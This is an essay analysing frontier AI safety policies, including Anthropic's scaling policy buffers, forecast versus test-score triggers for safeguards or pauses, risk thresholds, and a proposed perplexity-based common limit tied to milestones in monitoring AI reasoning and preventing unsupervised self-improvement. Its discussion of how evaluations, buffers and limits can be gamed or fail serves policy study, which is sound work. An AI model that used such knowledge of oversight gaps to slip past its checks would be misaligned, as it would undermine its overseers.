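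A contributor to the forecasts replied that Anthropic did not need such a percentage, because the warning scores and the sixfold safety buffer already covered the risk. An early pause would interrupt projects and move people between teams when they could have been preparing safeguards or better tests. Tying a pause to forecasts meant to guide research would also risk "pretty nasty epistemic distortions".

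The point about research is sound, but it implies that forecasts already trigger action. If a 30% probability is a reason to build harder tests and 5% is not, then some percentage in between is enough to fund them, and nobody had written down which.

The contributor was also right that attaching consequences to a forecast can distort it. A forecaster whose colleagues will lose months of work if the estimate reaches 30% has a reason to answer 25%. But warning scores create a similar temptation. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could respond to a warning score by designing a harder test that showed the model was still below the red line, so a team under pressure could argue about the test instead of the forecast.

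### The probability inside a buffer

The reply's weakest claim is that buffers cover the risk, because a buffer is only as reliable as its assumptions about growth and elicitation.

A sixfold buffer is 2.58 doublings of effective compute, so a model just short of the line where the buffer begins is 2.58 doublings short of danger if evaluators have put the line in the right place. In Anthropic's later example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, which is 0.79 doublings in the three months that the 2023 policy allowed between tests. Suppose that the standard deviation of this three-month growth is 0.35 doublings, and that the elicitation gap averages 0.5 doublings with a standard deviation of 0.6. Growth and the gap together then use up 1.29 doublings on average, and the chance that they use up the whole buffer is about 3%.

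Anthropic never published such a figure, but a developer that relies on a buffer accepts one. The table shows how the 3% changes with the assumptions. In the second and third rows, growth and the uncertainty about it both double.

| Change to the assumptions | Chance that the model is past the danger point by the next test |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Effective compute grows twice as fast | 29% |
| Six months between tests instead of three | 29% |
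| Elicitation gap averages a factor of five | 78% |

The developer would need a fourteenfold buffer to bring the 29% back down to 3%. The policy's other trigger, a test after every fourfold rise in effective compute, would not have helped, because a fourfold rise takes almost four months even at double the normal growth, and the three-month limit would still come first. The last row is realistic for a careless test, since Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques they studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

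The rate of growth can nearly double without anyone noticing at the time. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, a month before the forum exchange. The index measures capability rather than effective compute, so the speedup can't be applied directly to the 29%. Still, a developer with a fixed buffer has no reason to recalculate it when the trend changes, but publishing a crossing probability would require it to state a growth rate each time.

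### Cost divided by loss

In another forum discussion of Anthropic's first policy, a critic imagined its researchers estimating a 10% chance that the next fourfold scale-up would produce a model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The critic asked whether 10% was low enough to proceed, and what the downside of acting early would be. A defender of the policy replied that more sensitive tests could raise the chance of noticing danger signs in time as high as anyone wanted. That may be true, but it doesn't answer what to do at 10%.

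The standard answer in decision theory compares two costs. Let C be the cost of acting now, and let L be the loss from an uncovered crossing, in which a model is over the threshold without the safeguards it needs. If the probability of a crossing is p, a developer that acts pays C whatever happens, and one that waits loses p × L on average. Acting early is cheaper when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

The trigger is therefore the cost divided by the loss. With a cost of 1, the developer should act at 10% if the loss is 10 and at 1% if the loss is 100. In the invented example, the model has a 10% chance of being over the threshold today, so acting and waiting are equally good if the loss is 10, but the developer should have acted long ago if the loss is 100.

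The cost of acting is fairly easy to estimate, because a developer knows roughly what filters, security staff and a delayed launch would cost. The loss is much harder to estimate. It depends on both the chance that somebody exploits the crossing and the damage they would do, and many of the worst outcomes have no past cases to count.

When the loss is uncertain, the trigger depends on the average loss, which puts it near the low end of the range. If a loss of 10 and a loss of 100 are equally likely, the average loss is 55 and the trigger is 1.8%. Averaging the two individual triggers, 10% and 1%, would give 5.5%, which is three times too high. Very large losses have even more influence. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that the loss is 10 but sees a 10% chance that it is 1,000. The average is 109, so the trigger is 0.9%. If the developer drops the worst case, the trigger goes back up to 10%.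 Most of the argument about when to act will therefore be about the worst case, which has the least evidence.

A trigger near 1% also requires forecasters to estimate small probabilities accurately. A developer that makes six forecasts a year could not learn within any useful time whether events it gives a 1% chance actually happen 3% of the time.

The formula assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If safeguards would prevent only half of it, the trigger doubles, to 20% or 2% in the original example. Competition can also raise the trigger, because one developer's safeguards prevent less harm if attackers can use a rival's model instead. Developers also have a self-interested reason to choose a high trigger, since they pay the cost of acting while other people would suffer most of the loss. A company that counts only a tenth of a loss of 100 will wait until the probability reaches 10%,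 even though 1% would be the right trigger for society as a whole. So it makes sense for a regulator, or at least somebody outside the company, to set the value of L.

### Five responses instead of one

The forum reader asked about a pause, which is the most expensive response. A developer also has cheaper ones, and each has its own cost and prevents a different part of the loss, so one trigger probability can't be right for all of them. The table uses invented costs and sets the loss from an uncovered crossing at 100. Each row counts only the cost and protection added to the rows above it.

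| Response | Extra cost | Extra loss prevented if a model crosses | Trigger | Probability to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sooner | 0.2 | 10 | 2% | Crossing before the next test |
| Spend more on elicitation | 0.5 | 10 | 5% | Today's model is already above |
| Prepare safeguards | 2 | 20 | 10% | Crossing before they could be ready |
| Apply safeguards | 7.5 | 30 | 25% | Today's model is already above |
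| Pause | 18 | 30 | 60% | Next model crosses without adequate safeguards |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. A developer that needs four months to build new filters must base the decision to start on a four-month forecast, even if today's model is almost certainly below the threshold. Switching on existing filters takes little time, so the developer can base that decision on the probability that today's model is over the threshold.

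The invented model has a 10% probability of being over the threshold today and a 64% probability of being over it by the next test. The developer would therefore bring the test forward, spend more on elicitation and start preparing safeguards, but would not apply them yet. Whether it should pause depends on how the preparation goes. If there is a 20% chance that the safeguards will not be ready, independent of whether the model crosses, the probability that it crosses without safeguards ready is 64% × 20%, or about 13%. That is far below the trigger for a pause. If the safeguards have no chance of being ready, that probability is the full 64% and the developer should pause.

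Preparation also lowers the probability at which a developer should act, because filters that are already built and tested take less effort to switch on. This may be the best defence of Anthropic's decision in 2025 to apply ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, which might not have needed them. The forum critic similarly argued that some model will eventually be the first to cross, however wide the buffer is, and that it is safer if this happens at a company that already has the stronger safeguards in place.

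If the true loss is ten times larger, every trigger falls by a factor of ten, and the developer should pause at 6%. The order of the responses stays the same, so a developer could commit to it with some confidence and treat the percentages as provisional.

Graded triggers reduce the temptation to understate a forecast, though they don't remove it. If every response starts at 30%, a forecaster who reports 29% can spare colleagues all of them. With five triggers, a small change in the forecast affects at most one response. The temptation is greatest near the trigger for a pause, so a forecast alone is a poor basis for that decision. A policy could require forecasts above 60% from two independent panels, or one such forecast and a failed test.

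Honest forecasts can also cross a trigger for no good reason. The same invented model had a 10% chance of being over the threshold under one description of the elicitation gap and a 26% chance under another, just enough to require safeguards. To avoid repeatedly switching safeguards on and off, a developer can set a lower probability for removing them than for applying them. For example, it might apply them at 25% and remove them only when the probability falls below 10%.

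### Choosing the next test date

A developer can choose the highest crossing probability it will tolerate between tests and schedule the next test for the day the forecast reaches that figure. The table's first response, an earlier test, then doesn't need a separate negotiation each time.

Suppose the limit is 20%. The invented model's crossing probability rises from 10% today to 20% in a little under a month. Under the same assumptions, a model with a time horizon of 4 hours instead of 16 would take about seven months to reach 20%. If growth and the uncertainty about it both doubled, that model would reach 20% in a little over three months. A fixed six-month schedule is therefore slightly too frequent for the weaker model at normal growth and far too infrequent in the other two cases.

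This rule stops working when there is too little time to finish a test before the date. Under version 2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to complete a comprehensive assessment in about a month, so it could not have tested the 16-hour model again in time. More testing then cannot keep the probability under the limit, so the developer can only slow the development of its next model or apply safeguards as if the crossing had already happened.

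The 20% limit also needs a justification, which a developer can get by dividing the cost of a test by the loss from an uncovered crossing. A developer should tolerate less risk between tests when tests cost little, or when an uncovered crossing would take a long time to discover and repair.

### What verdicts do better

A rule triggered by a yes-or-no test result is easier to enforce than one triggered by a probability. If a policy requires safeguards once a model scores 0.80 on a named test, a regulator needs the score, the test and proof that the safeguards were in place. If the policy instead requires safeguards at a 25% probability, the regulator also has to decide whether a forecast of 24% was honest and reasonable. That is hard to judge because a forecaster can defend almost any number between 15% and 40% when the evidence is mixed.

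In 2024, Anthropic explained why it had decided in advance which evaluation results would count as warnings. It thought that clear commitments made it harder for the pressure to launch products to weaken its standards, though it accepted that the resulting thresholds might be somewhat crude or arbitrary. In the same post, it said it might explore forecasting as a further source of evidence.

An outsider with no special access soon showed how such a rule can be audited, by comparing Anthropic's original policy with its evaluation report for Claude 3 Opus. The policy seemed to require ASL-3 if a model passed half the autonomy tasks at least 10% of the time, but in the report the same result was only a warning score. The outsider argued that Anthropic should formally amend its policy before raising the threshold. If Anthropic had instead moved an internal forecast from 30% to 20%, nobody outside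 the company could have noticed.

Claims about the size of a risk are harder to audit, even for expert reviewers. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But they relied partly on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including their own tests and the absence of public reports that it had automated any key field. They would probably have disagreed if they had considered only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. A regulator who checked only whether the company and its reviewer reached the same conclusion would have missed this.

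Verdicts are also harder to argue down, at least while the tests work. Someone who wants to launch a product can persuade a panel to lower its estimate from 27% to 24% by questioning a few assumptions, but it is harder to deny that a model passed a test. Most of this advantage disappears once models saturate the tests. Anthropic's verdicts on Opus 4.6 and on CB-2 rested mainly on surveys and expert judgement, so they were forecasts or opinions without stated probabilities.

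A company can drop a voluntary rule, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it rewrote its policy and gave up what GovAI describes as an unconditional commitment to pause. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum essay about the rewrite, argues that such policies could do good without ironclad commitments. One hope was that if politicians became serious about the risk, they would treat companies' voluntary practices as a floor for regulation. That hope is a reason to prefer verdicts, because lawmakers can copy a test score and a required safeguard into a statute far more easily than a panel's forecasting method.

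A developer can combine the two by letting a forecast add duties but never remove them. A model that reaches the warning score gets the safeguards even if the panel puts the chance of danger at 2%, and a model below that score gets them early if the panel's probability exceeds the trigger. Nobody can use a low forecast to avoid safeguards that a test score requires, and a regulator can enforce the minimum without judging anyone's probabilities. The arrangement still gives worried forecasters a reason to exaggerate, so the developer needs to keep scoring their forecasts.

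### Limits on risk itself

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, discuss the more direct approach of stating how much risk is too much. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but for now rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

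A trigger probability can be calculated from the increase in risk a regulator allows and the increase that crossing the threshold would cause. Suppose a regulator allows a developer to raise the yearly probability of a large human-caused epidemic by at most 0.1 percentage points. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study put that probability at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. If one developer's unprotected model would account for the whole difference of 1.2 points, the developer may accept a crossing probability of up to 0.1 / 1.2, or about 8%. Someone has to choose the 0.1-point limit, but the calculation doesn't require putting a price on a life or a delayed launch.

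The 8% trigger depends on two survey medians, and the experts were asked about AI in general rather than one company's model. The trigger would be 33% if the real increase were 0.3 points and 2% if the increase were 5 points. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the difficulty of estimating risk to missing historical data, new kinds of failure, and complicated interactions between AI systems and their users. It also argues that choosing an acceptable level of risk involves moral trade-offs, which AI companies should not settle alone.

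Its brief describes another compromise, outcome-based thresholds, citing Meta's policy. The developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable and works out scenarios in which someone could use a model to cause them. Evaluators then test whether the model would uniquely enable any of these scenarios. This ties the test more closely to actual harm than a general capability threshold does, and the scenarios stay useful as models change. A developer would still need a forecast to know when its next model might enable one of them.

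### Common limits on measured capability

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to discuss limits that would apply to several developers. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed basing them partly on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A further limit with its own milestone would then follow.

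Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity on OpenAI's measure reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and suspects that nobody may be testing for them yet. The main attraction of the proposal is that a limit on general ability also applies to dangers nobody has thought of, which capability thresholds do not cover.

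It would be unusually easy to forecast whether any one model will break the limit. A developer can predict a large training run's loss from smaller runs, so it should know the answer before the large run starts, and the crossing probability would usually be close to 0% or 100%. The date when the industry will reach the limit is less certain. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*) estimate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would take about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. Seven weeks would leave little time to build a new kind of monitor after the first signs of trouble.

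Loss per token is not directly comparable across companies because their models split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. If the first splits the word into two tokens and the second into three, their losses per token are 0.6 and 0.4. A rule that stops models below 0.5 per token would stop the second model and allow the first. Supporters of the proposal replied that developers can easily adjust for this, for instance by measuring loss over the same amount of text, and that OpenAI had not yet suggested an exact formula.

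A developer could also game a perplexity limit. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would be high despite its capability. They still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write an adequate safety case, because it is a concrete number. Overall, they think a simple limit, in which developers train no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but weaker than other ways of slowing development.

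The more serious objection is that pretraining accounts for only part of a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, although o1 is far more capable. In a reply to Davidmanheim, Zach Stein-Perlman asks whether developers under the limit could do unlimited later training. Stein-Perlman also points out that developers would keep finding better algorithms while they waited, and could use them all as soon as the limit rose. A limit on computing power, or a compulsory delay before a company uses a new model, would address more of these problems.

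Anthropic responded on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve. Kaplan welcomed shared measures for pacing but thought a complete system would have to compensate for the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Kaplan described the aim as avoiding AI improving itself without human oversight. A few days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) had outlined legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement, risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable, and rejects comparing AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers' actions can change the odds.

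Common limits would remove one of the worst problems with a trigger that a developer sets for itself, which is that a company that stops loses ground to rivals that continue. Someone would still have to estimate where danger begins. If the dangerous capabilities arrive at 0.69, a limit of 0.70 leaves a small buffer and a limit of 0.68 leaves none, so whoever sets the limit has to judge how likely each case is.
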